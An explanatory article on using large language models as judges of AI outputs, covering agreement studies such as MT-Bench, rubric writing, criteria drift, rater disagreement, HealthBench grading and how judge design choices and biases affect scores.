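# Language models as judges: extending or replacing human evaluation

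## What an LLM judge does, and when it amplifies or replaces human judgement

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a piece of work against written criteria. The work is usually the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a program, but it can also be a student's essay. The judge receives the work and the criteria as text and returns a grade, often with a short explanation. The criteria and the grading scale together are called a rubric. People who grade with the same rubric are called raters, and their grades are called human grades.

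An LLM judge can apply a few people's standards to far more material than they could read. Its scores can also replace those people's verdicts, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should. The same model with the same prompt can do either, depending on how people use the judge.

### Why rules and raters both run short

Some outputs, such as answers to multiple-choice questions, need no judge because a short program can compare them with an answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) opens with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, buys bonds. Two chatbots, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, both answered that the money supply increases. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects their daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated its point about the money supply three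 times in slightly different words. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations, wrote a short passage each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Any reader can tell that Vicuna-13B's answer is more useful, even though nobody can write an answer key for the follow-up question.

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer. They work tolerably well where good outputs resemble one another, as in translation. They are less suited to the follow-up, because a good reply could discuss mortgages, savings or the price of food and share almost no wording with the reference. A wrong reply could also score well by copying most of the reference and adding a "not".

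Human raters can judge such answers, but they are expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid theirs $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Comparing six chatbots in every pairing on 80 questions takes 1,200 comparisons, which at those rates would cost $1,200 and take about 34 hours for a single opinion on each. Twenty chatbots would require 15,200 comparisons and more than 430 hours, and some of the comparisons would have to be repeated whenever a chatbot was updated. Raters also disagree, so one opinion per comparison is seldom enough. Some evaluators accept the expense. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that in the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, human evaluators judge every deliverable against one that a paid professional made.

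### One prompt, and three forms of judge

Condensed, the prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for comparing two answers runs roughly like this:

> Compare two assistants' answers to the question below. Weigh how helpful, accurate, relevant and detailed they are, and ignore their order and length. Explain your choice briefly, then write A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

The question and both answers follow, and the fixed letter at the end lets a program collect the verdict. A judge can pick the better answer and still misgrade it on one criterion. For the bond question, GPT-4 returned a paragraph that faulted LLaMA's answer as repetitive and soundly preferred Vicuna's, which it called "relevant and accurate". The praise for accuracy is harder to defend, since Vicuna had written that the Federal Reserve's purchases may push mortgage rates up, when buying bonds normally pushes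 rates down.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the general case as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt (the rubric, perhaps a reference answer or worked examples), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has to supply anything missing from x and C from its training, or do without it. If the work is a computer program and the prompt includes no record of running it, the judge can only base its verdict on reading the code. Newer judges can run code or search for documents before they grade, which gives them more evidence.

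Zheng and colleagues distinguished three forms:

- **Scoring one answer.** The judge gives a single answer a grade, for instance from 1 to 10. Costs grow only in step with the number of answers. The grades may miss small differences, though, and they may shift when someone swaps the judge model for a newer one.
- **Comparing two answers.** The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. This is the more sensitive form, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.
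- **Grading against a reference answer.** The prompt includes a correct or model solution. The paper tested this on ten maths questions, with two answers to each in both orders. Under the ordinary prompt GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems that it solved correctly when asked alone. With a reference answer the failures fell to 3 of 20.

GPT-4 itself had written those maths reference answers, in a separate step and without seeing the candidates' answers. Much of its trouble with grading maths had come from following the mistakes in those candidates' answers. A reference answer can be used with either of the other forms of judging.

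### What the 2023 study measured

The same paper supplied the number that made judges respectable. Its authors wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with a follow-up to each, covering writing, role-play, reasoning, maths, coding and similar tasks. Six chatbots answered them. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, then cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 voted on the same kind of pairs. The authors defined agreement as the chance that two graders, picked at random, vote alike on a question picked at random. For the first turn of each conversation, with GPT-4 comparing answers in pairs, the results were:

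| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater | 85% | 66% |
| Two raters | 81% | 63% |
| Random voting | 50% | 33% |

A second test drew on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. On 3,000 of those votes, GPT-4 matched the visitors 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% of the time including them. The test had no figure for how often two visitors agreed.

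The famous claim that GPT-4 agrees with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, is based on results that exclude ties. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the raters. It removed the close calls, including every pair on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. Agreement also depended heavily on how far apart the chatbots were in quality, ranging from 70% when raters found them about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better.

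A grader that tends to side with the majority will agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so GPT-4's 85% agreement with raters, against 81% among the raters themselves, doesn't mean that it judged better than a person. The paper's appendix gives an example. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement among the raters is one third. A judge that votes A matches two of the three raters, so its agreement with them is two thirds. To allow for this, the paper also reports how often a single rater matched the majority, and treats that rate as a ceiling for GPT-4. The ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 came near it when ties were excluded and fell well short when they were included.

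The finding is solid for chat answers to 80 questions, an early version of GPT-4, and votes on general preference. The authors were the first to draw broader conclusions from it, and later readers followed. After finding that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's, they used GPT-4 alone to score several newly trained models, and concluded that a small set of conversations could teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". They inferred the words in brackets from the earlier agreement, since no human rater had graded those models' answers. You and colleagues describe how, once judges seemed close enough to people on many open-ended tasks, developers across the field used their verdicts to rank models, to filter machine-written training data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained to produce whatever scores well.

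Testing theory distinguishes reliability, which is giving the same grade when the same work comes back, from validity, which is measuring what the grade is supposed to measure. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts when comparing two answers matched its verdicts when scoring each alone in 97% of cases without ties. This is good evidence of reliability, but a judge that rewarded only length would also be perfectly reliable. GPT-4's 85% match with raters is evidence of validity, but only for measuring which answer the raters liked better. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study largely set safety aside and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one vote. Researchers test separately for known biases of judges, such as favouring the answer that comes first.

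### How much now rests on a judge

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a figure for how much of its own AI research Claude now carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development. The figure comes from a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no person in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal work records, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

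Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Human raters could not easily have graded internal company records on this scale, so an LLM judge was a natural choice. But this meant that Anthropic's models rated how much of the company's work its models do, and the result bears on a public argument about how fast AI development should move. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work among the challenges Anthropic named.

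### Three questions that separate amplification from replacement

Amplification is the use of a judge in which people set the criteria and their grades can still overturn the result, while the judge extends those grades to more items. Replacement is the use of a judge in which its scores stand as the result and no human grade can change them. A reader can usually tell which is going on by asking three things about an evaluation:

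1. **Who set the criteria?** People may have written the rubric, or someone may have asked a model for one and accepted it unread.
2. **Are human grades the thing being estimated, or only a one-time licence for the judge?** In the first case every published figure is an estimate of what raters would have said, and the judge's scores are auxiliary data that help to make it. In the second, someone once compared the judge with people, found the match good enough, and has since reported the judge's scores as results in their own right.
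3. **Could new human grades change the result?** If a rater disagreed with the judge tomorrow, there would have to be some route by which the published number moved.

A hypothetical city library has a chatbot that answers 40,000 questions a month. The librarians wrote the grading rubric. Each month, the LLM judge grades all 40,000 answers, and the librarians grade a random sample of 200 without seeing the judge's scores. In May, the judge passes 90% of all the answers. On the sample, it passes 88% and the librarians pass 80%, so the library subtracts the eight-point difference from 90% and reports 82%. The judge amplifies the librarians' judgement here, because the reported figure would have been lower if they had graded more strictly.

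A hypothetical software firm sells automatic summaries of meetings. In January it asked a model to draft a rubric, and two employees graded 100 summaries. The judge agreed with them on 84, which everyone thought respectable. Since then the judge alone has scored each release, and the latest scored 93%. In September, after complaints, a manager reads 50 summaries and finds that 15 leave out deadlines agreed in the meeting. The rubric has no criterion for deadlines. She can report the problem, but the score stays at 93% because her grades don't feed into it. The judge has replaced human judgement, and this would be true even if the employees had carefully written the rubric themselves.

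For now, Anthropic's index falls between amplifying and replacing human judgement, because people outside the company devised the scale but models produced the ratings. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor metrics such as this one. If those evaluators grade a random sample of the same records and the 26% figure depends on their grades, the index will amplify human judgement. If they only confirm that Anthropic followed its procedure, the result will still be the models' ratings.

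Outside checks of this kind have practical limits. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so human graders might themselves disagree a good deal about it.

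### The case for each use

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge is sometimes justified. A developer who tries forty versions of a prompt in an afternoon needs a ranking by evening, and a poor choice does little harm if a better test comes later. Training runs and public leaderboards need grades around the clock, which human raters cannot supply. Human grades are also not always better. When a rater in the 2023 study voted differently from GPT-4, the interface showed the rater GPT-4's argument. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably made a mistake, while others may have been swayed by fluent writing, and the study had no way to distinguish the two.

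Amplification takes more human work than replacement, and that work is ongoing. The librarians have to find time for 200 grades every month. At a pass rate of 80%, those grades alone would leave a margin of error of about five and a half points either way. A good judge can narrow that margin, but a firm that wants to detect a one-point improvement may still need many more human grades than it wants to pay for. In return, the library can detect when its judge has gone wrong. If the questions change or the supplier updates the judge model, a shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the librarians' can reveal the problem, whereas the software firm had to wait for complaints. This check is worth the extra work when outsiders will rely on the figure, as they do with a safety claim or a published index.

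Amplification cannot improve on the judgement of the people it amplifies. If the librarians pass polite answers that are wrong, the 82% will accurately estimate how often librarians pass polite answers, whether or not those answers are right. Adding more judge scores won't fix this problem, which has to be corrected in the rubric and the raters.

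## Writing the rubric and collecting the human grades

The rubric and the human grades come first, before anyone writes a prompt for the judge. A team can produce them in this order:

1. Choose the people whose judgement the grades should represent.
2. Ask them to grade a first batch of real outputs as good or bad, with a reason for every bad grade.
3. Draft criteria from those reasons and from whatever standards the field already has.
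4. Grade a second batch with the draft, and revise the wording wherever it fails to decide a case.
5. Freeze a numbered version of the rubric and regrade the earlier batches with it.
6. Have several raters grade each item under the frozen version. They should not see one another's grades or the judge's, because a grade already seen pulls the next one towards it.

### Whose judgement counts

A library chatbot's replies matter to the borrowers who ask questions, the librarians who know the rules, and people who never use it, such as someone waiting for a book that the chatbot wrongly lets another borrower keep. These groups would not all write the same rubric. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a reliable judge has to model the preferences of a defined target population, so someone has to name that population first.

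To see how much it matters who writes the criteria, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked three groups to write them for the same tasks. The groups were ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users who had previously gone to a dietitian or a tutor for help, and five language models. The tasks included recommending a breakfast cereal, advising someone with Crohn's disease and giving a pupil an algebra hint.

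For the cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar, and at least 10% each of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One model's criterion called for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars and their possible impact, which leaves the grader to decide what counts as detailed. Lay users generally cared more about layout and plain language, while the models tended to restate the prompt. Expert and model criteria sometimes contradicted each other. For example, one dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", but a model's criterion required an explanation of it.

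It makes sense for each group to set the criteria it is competent to judge. Dietitians can decide whether a diet is safe, and patients whether they understood the advice. If a team averages the two groups' grades instead, a clear but dangerous answer may get a middling grade that nobody in either group would have given. Szymanski and colleagues recommend a similar division, with models limited to generic checks that an answer covers what the prompt asked for. They did not test whether any group's criteria lead to better scores from a judge, and with 20 human participants the differences they found are suggestive at most.

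### How grading changes the criteria

The procedure above puts grading before drafting because people change their criteria while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this effect, which appeared during tests of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a prompt's outputs.

A developer using EvalGen starts with a prompt and a set of outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria that an output can pass or fail, and the developer edits, deletes or adds to them. Developers can also grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions. For each criterion, they choose whether to check it with ordinary code, which suits a formatting rule, or with a prompt for an LLM judge, which suits something like tone. GPT-4 then writes several candidate versions of each check,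 and EvalGen runs them on the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades, then reports how well the chosen checks match them.

The match depends on two quantities. Coverage, c, is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail. The false failure rate, f, is the share of good outputs that they fail by mistake. EvalGen combines them in a harmonic mean:

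alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

A set of checks that fails everything has perfect coverage but an alignment of zero, because f is then 1.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes its own criteria without human input. Two of the researchers graded 100 machine-written product descriptions and found 49 of them bad. Using criteria that people had edited and only 16 of the grades, EvalGen produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad descriptions. SPADE used all 100 grades and produced nine checks that caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, extracting information from 84 calls between doctors and patients, each system caught 33% of the bad outputs. Human editing helped on one of the two tasks, and the resulting checks were still far from good enough to use unsupervised.

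The more influential result came from watching nine industry practitioners use the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them, without treating hashtags as entities. Five of the nine added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

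The hashtag rule caused more trouble. Some outputs dropped the symbol but kept the name, so that "#Nike" became "Nike". One participant thought this should fail and another thought it was fine, but EvalGen gave both the same check, which only searched for the hashtag character. A third participant said of such cases, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

So nobody can complete a rubric of this kind in advance. People write a criterion for the cases they have in mind, and a real output can present a case they hadn't thought of. The outputs depend on the prompt and the model, so a developer who changes either can expect new cases. Even a length limit may depend on the outputs, since one participant wanted to see how the lengths were distributed before deciding which were abnormal. Shankar and colleagues considered the objection that their participants would have settled on fixed criteria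 given another hour or two. They doubted it, because participants changed their criteria in response to the outputs, and they compared the situation to courts of law, where new cases keep criteria from ever fully settling.

This finding comes from nine developers working on a single short task, so it may not hold for every rubric. But researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab have reported the same pattern from user studies of technologists evaluating model outputs. Their tool, MetricMate, lets people break a broad criterion into smaller testable statements and revise them as they go.

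### Learning from the outputs or fitting to them

A less flattering explanation of drift is that people adjust their standards to whatever outputs they happen to see. Szymanski and colleagues raise this possibility and compare it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on other data. Their participants wrote criteria first from the task description alone and then after reading three model outputs, so the researchers could see how the outputs changed the criteria.

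Some of the changes look like real discoveries. When an output on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. She had a professional reason to reject them but hadn't thought to mention them earlier.

Other changes look more like imitation. After reading an answer that opened by saying the cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is an ideal choice. Neither group of experts wrote any criteria about visual formatting before reading the outputs, but afterwards the dietitians averaged 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. Across all three groups, new criteria tended to converge on features already present in the outputs. This tendency was strongest in the models, whose new criteria described what was in the outputs and added nothing about what was missing.

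We can't tell from the study how much of the drift was learning and how much was imitation, because everyone working on a task read the same three outputs. A better test would give different outputs to two similar groups. If their rubrics then diverged, the groups were taking their standards from the outputs.

Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors update their rubrics as they discover common errors, while Szymanski and colleagues cite the advice to write the rubric before reading any student's work. A team can do both by having experts list their criteria from the task alone, before step 2, and mark every later addition with the output that prompted it. Before freezing the rubric, the experts can try those additions on a new batch of outputs from a different model. If a criterion affects no grades in the new batch, or the expert who added it no longer wants to apply it, it was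 probably a reaction to one output.

### HealthBench, a rubric from physicians

Most rubrics apply the same criteria to every item. Experts can instead write criteria for each question, stating what that particular patient or borrower needs, but this takes much more of their time. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria for grading AI replies in medical conversations, and an LLM judge checks whether each reply meets them.

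When an item has several criteria, people have to decide how much each one counts as well as how to word it. Suppose a borrower asks the library's chatbot how to replace a lost card. The librarians award 5 points for naming the right desk and 3 for a reminder to bring identification, and they deduct 4 for an invented fee. A reply that names the desk and invents a fee earns 1 point of a possible 8, or about 13%. If the librarians deducted only 1 point for the fee, the same reply would earn 50%. Two librarians could therefore agree on which criteria each of two replies meets and still disagree about which reply is better.

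HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether particular replies met particular criteria, which can be used to check the judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five recent models as judges on 1,000 of these items and took the physicians' majority verdict as the standard. They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages a score for "met" verdicts and a score for "not met" verdicts, penalises both misses and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The majority vote of the five judges scored 0.68 with the guideline written for human annotators and 0.62 with HealthBench's official grading prompt.

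Physicians often disagree with one another on these items too. Han and Kim compared the judges with physicians on only about 650 of the 799 items they had set aside for evaluation, apparently mainly because they excluded ties. Nearly one item in five therefore seems to have had no majority for a judge to match.

The wording of a criterion can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. A reply meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more context. Han and Kim tested this criterion with a reply containing only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the requirement, but then returned the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, without an explanation. It would be safer to ask the judge whether the reply requests more context and have a program convert "yes" into a fail.

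### Clarifying a rubric without asking anyone

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording probably allows more than one reading, and a model can rewrite it at almost no cost. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether automatic rewriting repairs such confusing criteria. They used the HealthBench items and two older datasets: SummEval, which contains news summaries with expert grades, and USR, which contains replies in conversations about assorted topics.

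Their method never looks at a human grade:

- An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into small criteria. HealthBench's criteria already came in 34 categories, which it left as they were.
- Five judges (three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google) apply every criterion to a fifth of the data. For each criterion, a program counts how often pairs of judges reach different verdicts.
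- The editor rewrites the most contested criteria, up to five for each quality under assessment and never more than half of them. It sees the items that split the judges and the reasons they gave, and it adds examples where it can.

As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of criteria drawn at random from the rest. The judges then graded the remaining four fifths of the data under each version of the rubric, and Han and Kim brought in the human grades only after that. The table gives the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals in brackets.

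| | Judges' agreement with one another | Judges' agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The first column uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several graders that allows for chance. The second uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable. On SummEval, agreement among the judges clearly rose, by 0.074 more than under the random control, so choosing the contested criteria helped. Their agreement with the experts did not change detectably. On USR, the gain in agreement among the judges was below 0.05, which Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. On HealthBench, the apparent fall in agreement with physicians was not statistically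 significant after they corrected for running nine tests.

On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly better with people after the random rewrites used as a control than after the targeted ones. None of these differences was conclusive, but they are not encouraging for the method.

An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts can find out that a criterion has two readings, but not which one the human graders had in mind. For example, judges may disagree over whether a "complete answer" must give the library's opening hours. If the editor changes the criterion to require the hours, the judges will agree, even if the librarians never wanted them included.

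Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between consensus and accuracy on a larger scale in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one rubric with verifiable answers.

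Disagreement among judges is still useful. Han and Kim cite CalibratedRubric, whose developers deleted criteria that judges could not apply consistently, after which agreement with human grades rose. However, the rubric then measures less. Han and Kim's own null result also has limits. They did not test whether the rewritten rubrics were equivalent to the originals, so a small benefit remains possible, and on HealthBench the rewrites affected only 5 of the 34 categories.

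Han and Kim advise using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, then asking people or checking the original instructions to decide what each one should mean. Asking people need not cost much. Han and Kim spent $237 on grading by the judges. At $1 per comparison, which raters earned in the 2023 study of GPT-4, that would buy about ten human verdicts on each of the 23 criteria that the editor rewrote, although physicians would charge much more.

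### Why raters disagree

Human graders also disagree, and the right response depends on the cause. Suppose two librarians pass a reply about whether dogs may enter the building and a third fails it. The third may have misread the reply, she may have taken "complete" in the rubric to require a mention of assistance dogs, or she may understand the rubric as her colleagues do but believe that a public library should never answer so curtly.

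If the grader misread the item, she will usually notice when she grades it again some weeks later without seeing her earlier grade. Asking for her reason will reveal any problem with the rubric's wording, which the team can fix before freezing the rubric. If she still fails the reply after both steps, she holds a different view of what the library owes its borrowers, and the team should not use rubric training to change it. The team can report the disagreement or give the decision to whoever sets the library's policy.

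Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study items for which more than one grade is correct, either because the item or the criterion is ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. They call such grading tasks indeterminate. In their model, each rater has a set of grades that they would accept as reasonable after careful thought. A lapse of attention may alter that set. If the form then allows only one answer, the rater has to pick one grade from it. In symbols:

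O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the distribution of considered sets across all raters, E adds their errors, F describes how raters choose when they must give a single grade, and O is the distribution of grades the team receives.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that θ* can't be recovered from O, even if no rater makes a mistake, unless the form has an option for every set of grades a rater might find reasonable. Suppose ten raters grade two replies, and each reply gets six passes and four fails. For the first reply, all ten are certain of their grades. For the second, the six who passed it would have accepted a fail as equally reasonable. The recorded grades are identical, but four of the ten raters accept a fail for the first reply and all ten accept one for the second. Raters can record this difference if the form lets them tick every grade they find reasonable, or if it has a "could be either" option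 with a clear instruction on when to use it.

### What the majority grade hides

Teams usually reduce several grades to the most common one and then check whether the judge matches it. The two replies above would each be left with a single "pass". Guerdan and colleagues show how this can affect which judge a team chooses, using Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. Raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", or a combined option for comments that were either hard to call or not toxic. Nobody knows how many raters who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic".

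If none of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the best of five judges at deciding which comments to block, and it agrees with the raters' collective view on 61% of comments, against 6% for Mistral Small. If 30% would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet's agreement falls to 55% and Mistral Small's rises to 84%. The usual method of checking against the most common grade still selects Sonnet, which now performs about a third worse than the best judge available. All of these models are old, but the problem has nothing to do with their age, because the ranking depends on how many raters would have accepted "toxic", and nobody asked them.

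The number of grades each item needs depends partly on how much raters disagree. If 60% of all possible raters would pass an item, a single rater gives the minority verdict 40% of the time, a majority of three raters 35% of the time, and a majority of nine 27% of the time. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, moving from one grade per item to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. A form that let raters give every answer they considered reasonable did as well with one grade per item as an ordinary form did with three. Rater errors distorted estimates of how common a fault was, but they mattered less for choosing between judges, because a mistaken human grade affects the comparison for all of them.

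If a team keeps all the grades for each item, it can ask the judge to predict the share of raters who would pass it. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges for this by reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of people who gave grade k and qₖ is the probability that the judge assigned to it. Suppose six in ten raters pass a reply, and one judge puts the chance of a pass at 95% while another puts it at 60%. Both agree with the majority, so the usual check scores them the same, but the first has a divergence of 0.56 and the second has a divergence of zero. Only the second judge's probabilities show that the reply is contentious.

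Ordinary judges may well have this fault. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) argues that a judge can agree strongly with averaged human grades and still miss how much raters disagree, and in what pattern. It introduces a method that corrects a judge's internal activations without changing the model's weights, and tests it on four judges and 14 benchmarks. But the spread of human grades includes people's mistakes as well as their considered differences, so a judge trained to match it may learn to predict both. Careful forms and regrading are still necessary, because no adjustment to the judge can separate the two afterwards.

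### A grade is a proxy too

Even when raters agree, a grade only approximates what they care about. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an output he didn't think was bad, to be consistent with his earlier grades. Others were unsure of their grades on criteria such as word count, which a program can check better than a person.

The gap can be wider when the rater is not the person who needs the answer. A borrower who has lost a library card wants a new one, but the librarian grading the chatbot's reply records whether it looked correct and complete after a minute's reading. A reply that looks right will usually get the borrower a card, but it can meet every criterion and still send people to a desk that closes at noon. The library could find such replies by asking a few dozen borrowers each month whether they got what they needed. If many of the replies that passed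 didn't help the borrower, the rubric needs a new criterion and a new version number, and the raters need to grade again.

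## Building the judge and testing it for known biases

Once the librarians have frozen their rubric and graded a few hundred replies, they can build the judge. They have to pick a model, write its prompt, choose a scale and decide what else to include in its input. Then they have to test the judge for biases that researchers have found in many others. They should set aside some of the human grades for this testing, because a judge tuned on one set of grades will look better on that set than on new ones.

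### Which choices matter most

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared these choices within one study. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and the toxicity of about 500 sentences each, on four numerical scales and with three prompts of increasing detail. Ten to fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The models also marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives the average effect of changing each choice alone. Its last column covers only the 47 exam answers on which the judges disagreed most.

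| Choice | Shift in sentiment rating (points) | Shift in toxicity rating (points) | Verdicts changed on contested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 36.5% |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | not tested | not tested | 13.5% |

The choice of model matters most overall, and it largely determines whether a judge scores too high or too low. The rating scale has a large effect on toxicity scores, mainly because of one scale that ran from −3 to 3. The judges apparently treated 0 as "neutral", so they scored harmless sentences too close to the middle of the scale instead of at the bottom. Without that scale, the effect falls to 0.07 points.

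No model was the best judge in every set-up. GLM-5.3 agreed with human graders more than any other judge did in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups, but came ninth in two others. A team would do better to test two or three candidates against its own human grades than to adopt the winner of someone else's comparison.

On the exam answers, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, which is about 21 mistakes in 600. Roughly 17 of those 21 would be wrong answers that the judge accepted with the shortest prompt, compared with 11 with the most detailed prompt. Total accuracy barely changed, so a team that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference. The 96.5% is also somewhat inflated, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct judgment.

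Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the grade because a language model writes its output in order, so a grade that comes first can't depend on the explanation. But extra reasoning seems to add little, since switching ten judge models from medium to low reasoning effort affected neither their accuracy nor the kind of mistakes they made. All ten reason before answering by default, so the result doesn't cover models that answer immediately.

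### Scales, criteria and examples

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the students' average grades and the models' was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100, and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

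This is modest support for a 0 to 5 scale. Much of the dip at 0 to 10 came from the six male students, whose agreement with one another fell from 0.904 to 0.836 while the women's hardly changed. Agreement varied far more with the task than with the scale. On 0 to 5, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for open-ended chat answers, where agreement was highest on 0 to 10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test 0 to 5, and in their study the finest scales gave the scores closest to people's. The safest course is for a team to describe what each point means, avoid scales with a misleading zero, and never compare scores from different scales.

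A prompt can ask the judge to grade one criterion or several at once. Grading several at once takes fewer readings of each item, but the order of the criteria may affect the grades. The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores may also affect them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines both effects and proposes repeating the grading with the list rotated, so that every entry appears equally often in every position, then averaging the results. For four criteria, this takes eight readings of each item. Using a separate prompt for each criterion takes only four, and the order of the criteria can't affect the grades.

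Human-graded examples show the judge where the boundaries between grades lie. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, prompts with examples and detailed instructions brought the judges' toxicity ratings closer to people's but made almost no difference to their sentiment ratings, which were already close. The effect of the examples can't be separated from that of the instructions in that study. Mukherjee and colleagues tested 42 judges, including several trained versions of the same models. Only the versions that used human-graded examples improved on all four of their criteria for health advice. Even then, the best judge's correlation with people was only 0.184.

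### What the judge has to see

A user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost, although the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. Given the passages as well, the judge flagged the reply immediately.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the AI company Hosho, gave three judges the same outputs with and without the source material. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775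 and 0.795 with it, so even the worst judge with the source easily beat the best judge without it.

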